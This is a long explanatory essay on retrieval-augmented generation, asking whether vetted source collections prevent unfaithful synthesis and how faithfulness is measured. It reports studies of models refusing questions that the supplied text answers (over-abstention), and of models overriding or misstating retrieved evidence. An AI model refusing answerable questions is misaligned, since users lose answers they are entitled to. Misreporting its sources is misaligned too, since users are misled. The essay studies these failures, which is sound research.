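# Whether restricting retrieval to vetted sources prevents unfaithful synthesis

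## What restricting retrieval to vetted sources is meant to do

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a computer system fetches documents for a question and a language model writes the answer from them. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and uses this to produce new text piece by piece. Retrieval gives the model relevant text to use in addition to what it learned in training, like a student in an open-book exam.

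Many operators let the system fetch only from a vetted collection, a set of documents that someone chose or approved in advance as reliable. This might be a database of court decisions, a body of medical guidelines or a newspaper's own archive. They hope that a system with only good documents will write only good answers. But the system can still produce unfaithful synthesis, which is text that contradicts the sources it was written from, adds to them or changes what they mean.

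### From question to cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits each document in the collection into chunks. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) used chunks of 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with 50 tokens of overlap between neighbours. A separate model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

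When a question comes in, the system computes an embedding for it and retrieves the chunks whose embeddings are nearest. Elchafei and colleagues retrieved five chunks in their experiments. Some systems then rank these chunks again by relevance and keep only the best. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists this as a separate step between retrieval and generation.

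In the generation stage, the system puts the remaining chunks and the question into a single prompt, and the language model writes an answer. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) expresses this step as a formula. The model draws each new token y<sub>t</sub> from the distribution p(y<sub>t</sub> | y<sub>&lt;t</sub>, x, r), where x is the question, r is the retrieved passages and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the text so far. Conditioning on the passages makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, but the formula does not require the text to follow from r, and p still depends on what the model learned in training. Many tools then add links from statements in the answer to the documents behind them.

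Retrieval can improve greatly on a model working alone. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research tools, gives the example of asking for the year of a court decision. A model may well remember the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, but for an obscure case it may produce a realistic-looking year that is wrong. A system with retrieval can look the case up and copy the date.

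Newer systems search more than once. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) surveys "agentic" designs, in which the model decides when to search, rewrites its query based on earlier results and stops when it has enough information. In the paper's formal description, the retrieved passages and the model's intermediate conclusions go into the same working memory, which the model uses to produce the final answer. So even if every document is vetted, the answer is based partly on the model's own conclusions.

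Restricting retrieval to a vetted collection changes which documents the search can reach. It leaves the language model as it was.

### What vendors have promised

Legal publishers have made the boldest claims. LexisNexis launched its research tool Lexis+ AI in October 2023 with the phrase "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Hallucination is the usual word for output that a model makes up. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, told customers that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". The preprint of the legal study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), reproduces Casetext's explanation that it had limited CoCounsel to answering from known, reliable sources or not answering at all. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, likewise credited its "trusted content".

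Vendors' promises are narrower than they sound. Serena Wellen of LexisNexis wrote, in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". On its narrowest reading, that means the link leads to a real document. The preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* shows how little this guarantees. Asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist, Lexis+ AI cited *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion. As the preprint points out, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also have hallucination-free citations in this sense. Mike Dahn of Westlaw made a similar concession in LawNext's *Major Thomson Reuters News Westlaw Gets Generative AI Research Plus Casetext Integration* (2023), calling freedom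 from hallucination "a relatively low bar" because an answer can clear it and still be wrong.

Google has made a related claim about AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. These draw on open-web pages filtered by Google's ranking system, a looser form of the same safeguard. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post of May 2024, Google wrote that the summaries "generally don't 'hallucinate'" because they are built to show only information backed up by top web results. It blamed most errors on misread queries or nuances of language and a shortage of good pages. In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google repeated the claim but conceded that the systems may misinterpret web content or miss context. Misinterpreting a page is unfaithful synthesis under the definition above, even if it isn't called a hallucination.

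### Faithful and factual

Much of the confusion comes from treating faithfulness and factuality as the same property. Fadeeva and colleagues call a claim faithful if the retrieved documents entail it, meaning that the claim must be true if the documents are. They call it factual if it is true according to established, verifiable knowledge.

An invented passage shows how the two come apart. Suppose that a newspaper's archive contains this report:

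> The Marl Bridge opened in 1932. In May, inspectors found cracks in two of its eight piers. The contractor, Orrin & Sons, said the bridge was safe for cars.

Suppose also that the reporter got the year wrong (it was 1931) but the rest of the report is accurate. The other six piers are sound, the bridge carries a tram line, and the contractor's assurance is mistaken. A system answering from this passage might write any of the following.

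| Sentence in the answer | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found cracks in two of the bridge's piers. | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge opened in 1932. | Yes | No |
| The bridge carries a tram line. | No | Yes |
| The bridge is safe for cars. | No | No |
| The bridge's piers are all cracked. | No | No |

The tram line is an unsupported addition because it is true but does not appear in the passage. The sentence about safety loses attribution, since the passage supports only the claim that the contractor *said* so. The last sentence overgeneralises from two piers to eight. "The bridge opened in 1931" would be a contradiction because it conflicts with the passage, even though the date is right. A model that drew the correct year from its training data would therefore be factual but unfaithful. If the answer also included an invented quotation from a commuter complaining about the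 cracks, that would be fabrication, which covers invented events, people and documents as well as quotations.

Real cases are often as small as these. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rechecked a public set of model-written answers and marked errors that earlier annotators had missed. In one, the source counted 100 people ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another, the source described Turkey as the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and the model called it a "common route" for joining a terrorist group. In a third, the source reasoned conditionally about whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone*, and the model presented the reasoning as settled. Unsupported generalisation made up 39% of the 3,540 newly marked stretches of text, errors of number or logic 25%, and inference presented as fact 18%. Because earlier annotators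 had overlooked these errors, the shares lean towards kinds that are hard to notice.

Researchers disagree about whether truth or faithfulness to the retrieved text matters more. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that a true statement should not count as a hallucination merely because the retrieved text lacks it, and that for fact-checking it is more important to catch false claims than unfaithful ones. Yu and colleagues judge claims against the retrieved text alone, because in many deployments the documents are the authoritative record. For example, whether a subscription includes priority support depends on the current policy, not on what a model knows about subscriptions in general. This standard also lets anyone check a claim by reading the documents. It seems the better fit for a vetted collection, because the operator chose the documents so that users could rely on them. If the model adds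 a true statement from memory, the statement appears to have the collection's backing even though it was never vetted.

### The argument behind the safeguard

The case for vetting rests on the argument that if every statement in the sources is true, and the sources entail every claim in the output, then every claim in the output must be true. But vetting directly affects only the first condition, because whether the sources entail the output depends on what the model writes.

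Neither premise holds perfectly in practice, so it helps to put numbers on them. Take one claim in an answer and the source statement behind it. Let q be the chance that the source statement is true, and f the chance that it supports the claim. If the claim is false, then either the source statement was false or it did not support the claim (or both). The chance that at least one of two things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so

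share of false claims ≤ (1 − q) + (1 − f).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the general theorem behind this, which is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties.

Suppose q is 0.95, an arbitrary figure, and f is 0.89, since *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 11.0% of claims were unsupported by the cited pages. At most 5% + 11% = 16% of claims are then false. Perfect vetting (q = 1) would lower that maximum to 11%, and no further improvement in the sources could reduce it. Vetting helps more when the original sources are less accurate. For an unvetted collection with q = 0.70, perfect vetting would lower the maximum from 41% to 11%.

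These are ceilings, and the true share of false claims may be well below them, because an unsupported claim can still be true, like the tram line. Fadeeva and colleagues split the probability accordingly:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful).

With perfect sources, every faithful claim is true, so only the unfaithful 11% of claims can be false. If six in ten of those happened to be true, 4.4% of all claims would be false. The share of false claims would reach 11% only if every unfaithful claim were false.

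Synthesis makes the sources matter more. A claim that combines three documents needs all three statements to be true, so each statement's chance of being false raises the ceiling on the claim's chance of error. With q at 0.95 for each document and f still at 0.89, that ceiling is 26%, of which vetting could remove 15 points.

All of this concerns false claims. The share of *unfaithful* claims is 1 − f, which does not include q. Vetting could therefore make a system's answers truer without making them more faithful, unless a better collection also raises f.

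### Four faults

A wrong or misleading answer can come from four different places, and vetting does not treat them alike.

Vetting is meant to keep bad sources out of retrieval. In May 2024, people who asked Google how many rocks they should eat got an AI Overview based on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google noted that the overview had linked to the page "faithfully" and attributed the error to the page. Excluding satire from the collection would have prevented this error.

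A good source may not fit the question. Legal texts that look alike can come from different jurisdictions or periods, and Magesh and colleagues observe that most retrieval systems measure relevance by text similarity. In one of their examples, Lexis+ AI answered an abortion-law question with the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had discarded in 2022. According to the preprint of *Hallucination-Free?*, it cited a real case that no court had overturned but that described the old standard. Vetting each document on its own does not help, because nothing is wrong with the document, but a carefully kept collection can help if it records which rulings still stand and the system uses that record.

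Sometimes retrieval finds no source that answers the question, either because the collection lacks one or because the search misses it. Vetting can make this more common, since a small approved collection will lack some answers that the web has. The model should then decline to answer (abstention), but it may fill the gap from memory instead.

Finally, the model may misreport a sound, relevant source that it has retrieved, as in the sentences about the bridge's safety and its piers. The four faults can look the same to a user, who sees only a wrong sentence with a link.

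### Can a better collection solve the problem?

Vendors of vetted systems tend to say that restricting retrieval can largely prevent unfaithful synthesis. In *Why your legal AI needs more than the open web*, Valerie McConnell of Thomson Reuters says, "The problem wasn't the model; it was the noise in the data". Thomson Reuters' *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom* claims accuracy above 95% for tools built on curated legal databases but cites no study, while Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in between 17% and 33% of answers from such tools. The same Thomson Reuters article blames the web content on which public AI systems are trained, which conflates training with retrieval. CoCounsel still combines its vetted collection with a general-purpose model that has general training, since McConnell says the company keeps testing models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic so that CoCounsel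 runs on the best one available.

The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) gives a more careful version of this position. It describes the effectiveness of RAG as "tightly coupled" with the quality and relevance of retrieval, because the model bases its text on the retrieved material and passes on its errors. A good collection might even raise f. McConnell points out that web copies of judgments do not always clearly label majority and dissenting opinions, which leads models to misstate what a court held. Clear labels should make that misreading rarer.

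The opposing position is that models generate unfaithful answers even when retrieval is restricted to vetted sources. Elchafei and colleagues conclude that better retrieval often does not produce more faithful answers. They put 11,007 medical sub-questions to three models under three conditions: told to use only the retrieved passages, free to combine the passages with memory, and given no passages. On average across the models, they classed 28.4% of cases as "overridden", meaning that the model had relevant evidence but relied on its memory instead, compared with 7.0% in which retrieval had found nothing relevant.

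I would not rely heavily on that ratio. All three models received passages from the same retriever, yet the retrieval failure rate is 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.2% for GPT-4o mini. Whether a search fails should not depend on which model reads the results, so the categories probably partly reflect how each model reacts to the instructions. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

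Still, a model may misreport even excellent documents. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of text about a general rule may follow that rule over a retrieved exception. They add that legal documents are hard to combine correctly because they assume so much background knowledge. If so, a specialist collection could lower f by giving the model harder material to report.

The disagreement is about whether fidelity depends on the collection. Xu and colleagues' test is that better sourcing would fix fidelity if good sources reliably led to supported claims, but could not do so alone if source quality and support were largely independent. The positions also predict different results when a model already has the right document. Unsupported claims should then become rare if the collection is the main problem, but persist if the generation stage is.

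## How faithfulness to a source is measured

Testing either prediction requires counting unsupported claims, and the count depends on the method used to identify them. Most methods come from research on automatic summarisation, since a summary should also contain only what its source supports.

### From shared words to single facts

For years the standard score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Researchers usually report F1, a kind of average of precision (the share of the summary's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the summary).

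Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, illustrate a weakness of ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. They compare the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" with "I am not writing my paper in Vancouver". If the first is the reference, the second contains all seven of its words plus "not", so recall is 1, precision is 7/8 and ROUGE-1 is 0.93. ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words, is 0.77. The scores are high even though the sentences contradict each other, because ROUGE gives every word equal weight. ROUGE also doesn't compare the summary with the source.

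QAGS scores a summary by comparing answers to questions. A program extracts names and noun phrases from the summary, and a model writes questions to which these are the answers. Another model then answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the score is the average word overlap between the paired answers. In one example, the source is a rugby report in which Joel Moon scored his first try of the season and Ryan Hall went to the sin-bin. The summary credits the try to Kevin Sinfield and says Hall was sent to "Leeds Rhino". The question about the try gets two different answers, and the question about Hall has no answer in the source. Only a question about the number of matches gets the same answer twice, so these three questions would give a score of 1/3.

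Wang and colleagues compared both scores with people's judgments of 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The correlation was 17.7 for ROUGE-2 and 54.5 for QAGS, where 100 is perfect. On a second set of news summaries, which reworded their sources more freely, the correlations were only 9.0 for ROUGE-2 and 17.5 for QAGS.

Other researchers tried natural language inference models, which estimate the probability that one text entails another. Early attempts to use them on summaries were barely better than guessing, at 52% accuracy. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed this to text length, because researchers were applying models trained on single sentences to whole documents. In one of their examples, a model gave a 0.91 probability that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence.

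SummaC instead pairs every source sentence i with every summary sentence j and records the entailment probability E<sub>ij</sub>. It keeps the best match for each summary sentence and averages these over the N sentences of the summary:

score = (1/N) Σ<sub>j</sub> max<sub>i</sub> E<sub>ij</sub>.

In the same example, the best matches were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average to a score of 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the score would be 0.985. A trained variant, which uses the full distribution of probabilities instead of the maximum, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so random guessing scores 50%.

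The simple rule has two drawbacks for judging synthesis. Averaging dilutes errors, so a summary with the same unsupported sentence among nine good ones would still score about 0.89. And because the maximum is taken over single source sentences, a summary sentence that correctly combines two of them can score badly.

Sentences are also a coarse unit. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. They had three systems write short biographies, and annotators split these into atomic claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. For a text y with a set of atomic claims A<sub>y</sub> and a knowledge source C, the score is

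f(y) = (number of claims in A<sub>y</sub> that C supports) / |A<sub>y</sub>|.

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y), the fraction of claims in a response y that the knowledge source C supports, over the prompts that the model answers. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether C supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the statements in C do not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. A collection of court opinions would not meet them, because it contains dissents and overruled decisions that conflict with other opinions.

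If C is the set of documents that a RAG system retrieved or cited, f(y) becomes the support rate that most recent studies report.

### One summary, claim by claim

The invented report on the Marl Bridge can serve as a source again. In it, inspectors found cracks in two of the eight piers in May, and the contractor, Orrin & Sons, called the bridge safe for cars. Suppose that a system writes this summary:

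> The Marl Bridge, which opened in 1932, is safe for cars, although inspectors found cracks in two of its eight piers in May. It also carries a tram line.

| Atomic claim | Evidence in the report | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The Marl Bridge opened in 1932. | The same year | Yes |
| The bridge is safe for cars. | Only the contractor's assurance | No |
| Inspectors found cracks in two piers. | The same finding | Yes |
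| They found the cracks in May. | The same month | Yes |
| The bridge has eight piers. | The same number | Yes |
| The bridge carries a tram line. | None | No |

The report supports four of the six claims, so the support rate is 67%. That count includes the wrong opening year, because it appears in the report, but leaves out the real tram line, which the report does not mention.

Dividing the text differently would change the support rate. If the annotator treated everything about the cracks and piers as one claim, two of four claims would pass and the rate would be 50%. If the annotator scored whole sentences and failed any sentence with an unsupported detail, the rate would be zero. Support rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies divided their texts in similar ways.

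Checking a claim is harder when the evidence is scattered. Yu and colleagues have a model compare each claim with overlapping chunks of the source, and then with the whole source. In their example, an answer about a free trial states that verified new users can get one seven-day extension. The support is spread across three sentences, and no chunk contains all of them, so every chunk-level check marks the claim as unsupported, while the check against the whole source finds the support. Synthesis normally produces claims that combine several passages, and a verifier that checks only one chunk at a time can easily reject them by mistake.

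### Verifiers in current use

Human checking is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each biography checked. Large studies therefore use automated verifiers, whose designs vary considerably.

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small model that takes a document and a sentence and returns a score. A score above 0.5 means the sentence counts as supported. With several documents, the sentence passes if at least one supports it. Real errors are expensive to label, so the researchers created synthetic training examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when combined, then wrote a document containing all the pairs. Leaving out one sentence produced a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. The finished model performed about as well as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost.

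HHEM, from the company Vectara, compares the whole answer with the whole retrieved text and gives one score. The score is convenient for ranking models, but it does not show which claims are unsupported.

HallOumi, a model from the company Oumi, checks separately whether the source supports each sentence, and returns citations and an explanation with its verdict. A classifier version is faster. To test HallOumi, Oumi built a benchmark of 2,089 prompts, labeled by the model Llama 405B with some human involvement. A linguist agreed with 94.5% of the 760 labels sampled. HallOumi scored 77.2% on macro F1, which averages F1 over the supported and unsupported classes. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 58.8%, even though the labels came from a Llama model of that size. Either people corrected many of the labels or the model's verdicts depend heavily on the prompt.

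Many researchers give a general-purpose language model the source and the claim and ask whether the source supports the claim. The choice of model affects the measured support rate, because a stricter model would give a lower rate for the same text. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 in their checking system, the system caught 98% of the unfaithful answers in one test set instead of 72%. On a larger set, the same change raised the share caught from 92% to 99%, but the share of flagged answers that were actually unfaithful fell from 78% to 66%.

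Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tests a cheaper signal that needs no trained verifier. A language model computes how probable each word of a finished sentence is with the retrieved text c in the prompt and without it. For a sentence y of |y| tokens, the signal is

gap(y) = (1/|y|) Σ<sub>t</sub> [log p(y<sub>t</sub> | y<sub>&lt;t</sub>, c) − log p(y<sub>t</sub> | y<sub>&lt;t</sub>, ∅)].

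A small gap means the documents made little difference to the sentence, which may then have come from the model's memory. On one benchmark, a randomly chosen unsupported sentence had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen supported one 72% to 75% of the time, depending on the scoring model. Fact-checking models that read one chunk at a time did about as well. A fact-checker that read the full text and a language-model judge both did better, though the judge needed up to 47 times the computation. The gap was least reliable for short factual answers, because the scoring model may have memorized them and would then assign them a high probability even without the documents.

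### How well verifiers agree with people

*MiniCheck* also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten datasets in which people had labelled whether documents supported claims. The task is difficult because a verifier has to catch small errors. In the paper's example, a model summarised an interview about what airlines can control, writing that airlines blame weather and labour problems and that experts disagree. The expert in the interview disagreed about labour but conceded the point about weather, so one of the four atomic claims in the sentence lacks support.

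A verifier's average accuracy on such a benchmark may not show whether it compares systems reliably. *Verify with Caution* (2025) used LLM-AggreFact to examine verifiers and found that they misestimate the accuracy of some systems more than others. If a verifier underrates one system by ten points and another by two, it can rank them in the wrong order.

*FaithBench* (2024) tests detectors on 750 summaries of 75 articles. The articles were chosen because earlier detectors had often disagreed about summaries of them. Detectors got only about half of the cases right, but this is a poor guide to their accuracy on ordinary text because the cases were selected for difficulty. Language models used as judges did better on the same material in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), with balanced accuracy from 60.8% for a small Llama model to 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini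 at its high setting.

Some verifiers score worse against newer, more thorough labels. A second round of annotation on 408 answers in RAGTruth, a widely used benchmark of RAG output, raised the number of marked errors from 86 to 865. When Yu and colleagues tested HHEM against the new labels, every answer it flagged contained an error, but it flagged only 27% of the answers with errors. On their own re-annotation of 2,675 answers, it flagged 61% of the answers with errors. A team relying on HHEM would have overestimated how faithful these answers were.

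The human labels are uncertain. Wang and colleagues had three people judge each summary and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.51 for one set of articles and 0.34 for the other. In the datasets that Laban and colleagues collected, agreement ranges from 0.53 to 0.80 on a similar scale. Min and colleagues report raw agreement of 88% to 96% on atomic claims, which isn't directly comparable with the other scores because it includes matches that occur by chance.

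In *VERITYGATE* (2026), three raters checked 25 items and agreed in 74% of pairwise comparisons. The paper cites their disagreement as a reason to automate checking, since its verifier gives the same verdict on every run. That consistency is useful, but the verdicts can still be wrong.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found that people who label whole summaries seem to accept a summary if most of it is right, although by the usual definition one unsupported sentence makes it unfaithful. They had five language models judge every sentence in four benchmarks and compared the results with the human labels. In two benchmarks, all five models' judgments matched the human labels better when averaged over each summary than when combined under the strict definition. In the other two, the evidence was mixed.

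Manual checks support this reading. Outside the CNN and Daily Mail part of LLM-AggreFact, 40% of the multi-sentence summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models flagged. An annotator reviewed 28 of these sentences and confirmed that 22 were unsupported. In the CNN and Daily Mail part, 2% of the summaries labelled faithful contained such a sentence. Zhang and colleagues point out that a verifier can top a ranking based on such labels by accepting unsupported sentences as the annotators did.

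Some human labels in benchmarks are also ambiguous or wrong, so a verifier that disagrees with a label is not always mistaken. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used language models to find cases where a verifier's explanation looked complete, coherent and faithful. Human annotators then decided whether the verifier or the benchmark label was wrong.

### Correcting for a verifier's mistakes

If researchers know how often a verifier errs, they can adjust its results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does the Citation Matter?*, an audit of Google's AI Overviews on health questions. The verifier HallOumi checked 12,175 statements against the pages they cited and classed 47.1% as supported. The researchers also judged 100 statements by hand.

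| | People: supported | People: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallOumi: supported | 51 | 3 | 54 |
| HallOumi: not supported | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

HallOumi's labels differed from the human coders' on 19 statements, 16 of which only the coders had labelled as supported. If the coders were right, HallOumi correctly labelled 51 of 67 supported statements (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and 30 of 33 unsupported ones (a specificity of 90.9%).

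Let s be the true share of supported statements and o the share that the verifier reports. The reported share consists of supported statements that the verifier recognises and unsupported ones that it passes by mistake:

o = s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for s gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

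s = (o + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the audit's numbers, s = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 / 0.670, or 56.7%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. It widens the 95% confidence interval from 46.1–48.2% to 45.3–68.6%, because HallOumi's error rates come from only 100 statements. The specificity depends on 33 of those, of which HallOumi wrongly passed three. The corrected rate would have been 50% if it had wrongly passed six, and 62% if it had wrongly passed none.

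The correction also assumes that the human coders were right. Two coders each judged a separate batch, so no statement was judged by both. If they were as lenient as the annotators in *Averaging Bias*, some of the 16 statements that only they accepted may have been unsupported, and 56.7% would be too high. The counting rule was also lenient, because a statement was a whole paragraph or bullet point and passed if at least half of its factual sentences did. Neither percentage therefore measures how many statements the cited pages fully support.

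Verifier errors matter even more when unsupported claims are rare. If 2% of a system's claims are unsupported and the verifier is right 95% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims, it would correctly flag 1.9% of all claims and wrongly flag another 4.9%. The apparent rate of unsupported claims would be 6.8%, more than three times the real one. If a study reports that a few percent of claims are unsupported but hasn't validated its verifier, most of those flagged claims may be the verifier's mistakes.

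### High scores that mislead

A model that refuses every question makes no unsupported claims, so it scores 100% if refusals count as faithful. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) call this "faithfulness masking" in *Not All Needles Are Found*. To prevent models from answering from memory, they inserted invented facts into long stretches of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and asked questions about those facts. They scored whether a model found stated facts, drew correct inferences and avoided making things up. ChatGPT-5-mini, one of the four models tested, also graded the answers and agreed with a human on 59 of the 60 sampled.

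In half the runs, the prompt told the model to say so if the text did not contain the answer, and added "Don't make it up". With the longest text that ChatGPT-5-mini could take, this raised its faithfulness from 73% to 90%. But the share of stated facts that it found fell from 89% to 72%, and its inference score from 88% to 68%, because it refused questions that the text answered. The instruction did less harm to DeepSeek-v3.2-chat, which at its own maximum length gained three points in faithfulness and two in inference but lost two in finding facts.

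FActScore leaves refusals out of the average instead of counting them as successes. A model can still raise its score by answering only easy questions or by writing less, because the formula measures precision but not recall.

One way to measure faithfulness is to ask each question twice, once with a text that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical text that lacks it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* and report two error rates. Over-answering is the share of questions a model answers without the evidence, and over-abstention is the share it declines despite having the evidence. A model that refuses everything would score 0% on over-answering and 100% on over-abstention. Most of the 39 models they tested answered too readily, but a few declined too readily. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct answered without the evidence 12% of the time and declined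 despite having it 48% of the time.

Faithfulness scores can also be high because there is no source to contradict. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared ways of retrieving documents for 250 biomedical questions and included a condition with no documents. That condition scored 0.978 on faithfulness, while the conditions with documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers.

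Bal and Puhan call the result a measurement artefact. They describe the metric as checking whether the context supports every claim, but the software they used looks for claims that contradict the context. An empty context cannot contradict any claim, whereas a metric that measured support would have failed every claim made without documents. The difference also matters when documents are present. Nothing in the report on the Marl Bridge contradicts the tram line, so a metric based on contradiction would not flag it. A reader who sees a faithfulness score needs to know which definition produced it and what share of questions the system answered.

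### What a support rate leaves out

Even an accurate verifier can miss a dropped attribution. Min and colleagues found a biography of the actor Chadwick Boseman, generated by the search tool Perplexity, which said that his achievements would prove heroic. Wikipedia had quoted those words from a named *Guardian* journalist, and Perplexity copied them without the name. A check for matching words would find an excellent match. The human annotators marked the claim as unsupported, but a verifier can do the same only if it takes into account who said the words. Splitting text into claims can also remove attribution, for example by turning "the contractor said the bridge was safe" into "the bridge was safe". Yu and colleagues therefore instruct their splitting model to keep negations, quantities, dates and words that express uncertainty.

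Splitting a summary into atomic claims can also remove the connections between facts. For example, a summary might say "Inspectors found cracks after the contractor called the bridge safe", which suggests that the contractor spoke too soon. The source report supports both facts but does not give their order. If the list of atomic claims includes both facts but leaves out "after", the summary passes.

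MiniCheck accepts a sentence if any one document supports it, even if another contradicts it. In a legal database, a sentence that states an abandoned legal rule would pass because an old decision supports it, even if every document had been vetted.

Weighting every claim equally hides differences in importance. An answer with nineteen correct background facts and one invented drug dose has a support rate of 95%, the same as a twenty-claim answer whose only error is the year a hospital opened.

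Omissions do not affect the support rate. A summary that reads "Orrin & Sons said that the Marl Bridge was safe for cars" has a support rate of 100%, although it leaves out the cracks. In the health audit, missing content accounted for 89% of the points that answers lost on accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues could measure this only because physicians had listed what a good answer to each question should contain. The source documents cannot supply such a list, because they do not show which facts a particular reader needs.

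## Tests in which the model is given the right document

The simplest way to test generation separately from retrieval is to skip the search. A researcher puts a document in the prompt and asks the model to summarize it or to answer a question whose answer it contains. There is no search that could miss the source or return an irrelevant one, so any unsupported content comes from the generation stage.

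At best, vetting sources can do little more than ensure that the model always gets the right document. The model already has that document here, so vetting would not have prevented the failures in these tests unless the vetted documents were also easier to report accurately than the test documents.

### Early summarisers

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) compared five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles. Four systems each wrote one, and the fifth was the sentence the BBC journalist had written to introduce the article. Three trained annotators checked each of the 2,500 summaries against its article and marked any words the article did not support.

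They sorted these stretches into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, and an extrinsic one adds material that the article lacks. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the vote to be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and that Labour's Sadiq Khan was likely to be his main rival. One system wrote that "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" had been chosen as a candidate. This error is intrinsic because the article mentions Khan, but not as a former mayor. Another system called the winner "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because no Nigel appears in the article.

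More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained a hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning they added information that wasn't in the document, and over 90% of these additions were wrong.

The training data probably caused part of the problem. The systems trained on about 204,000 BBC articles, each paired with the journalist's introductory sentence, which often contains true facts that the article does not. For example, the journalist's sentence for the Goldsmith story dated the election to 2016, a year the article never mentions. A system that imitates such sentences learns to add details without having the journalist's knowledge of the story.

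### Models that follow instructions

Most current systems use instruction-tuned models, which developers train further on requests paired with good responses. An operator can tell such a model to use only the supplied text. These models have also learned from far more text than the 2020 systems, so what they add from memory is more likely to be true. Among the systems Maynez and colleagues tested, those that had learned from general text before training on the BBC articles already had the highest share of true additions.

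Instructions did not eliminate the problem. RAGTruth is a human-labelled set of answers that models wrote from supplied passages, including answers from two small Llama models of 2023. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used part of this set. In that part, annotators had marked a hallucination in 510 of 989 answers (52%) by the smaller model (7 billion parameters) and in 399 of 989 (40%) by the larger one (13 billion).

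These rates are old and, if anything, too low. When Yu and colleagues relabelled RAGTruth's test set, they found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original annotators had. RAGTruth is still useful because people read the answers, whereas the large current rankings rely on automatic judges.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, which makes the verifier HHEM, has ranked models on summarisation since 2023. Vectara asks each model to summarise every article in a private collection. The prompt restricts the model to the passage, includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge", and limits the summary to a fifth of the article's length. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate excludes articles that the model declines to summarise, and the leaderboard separately reports how many it did summarise.

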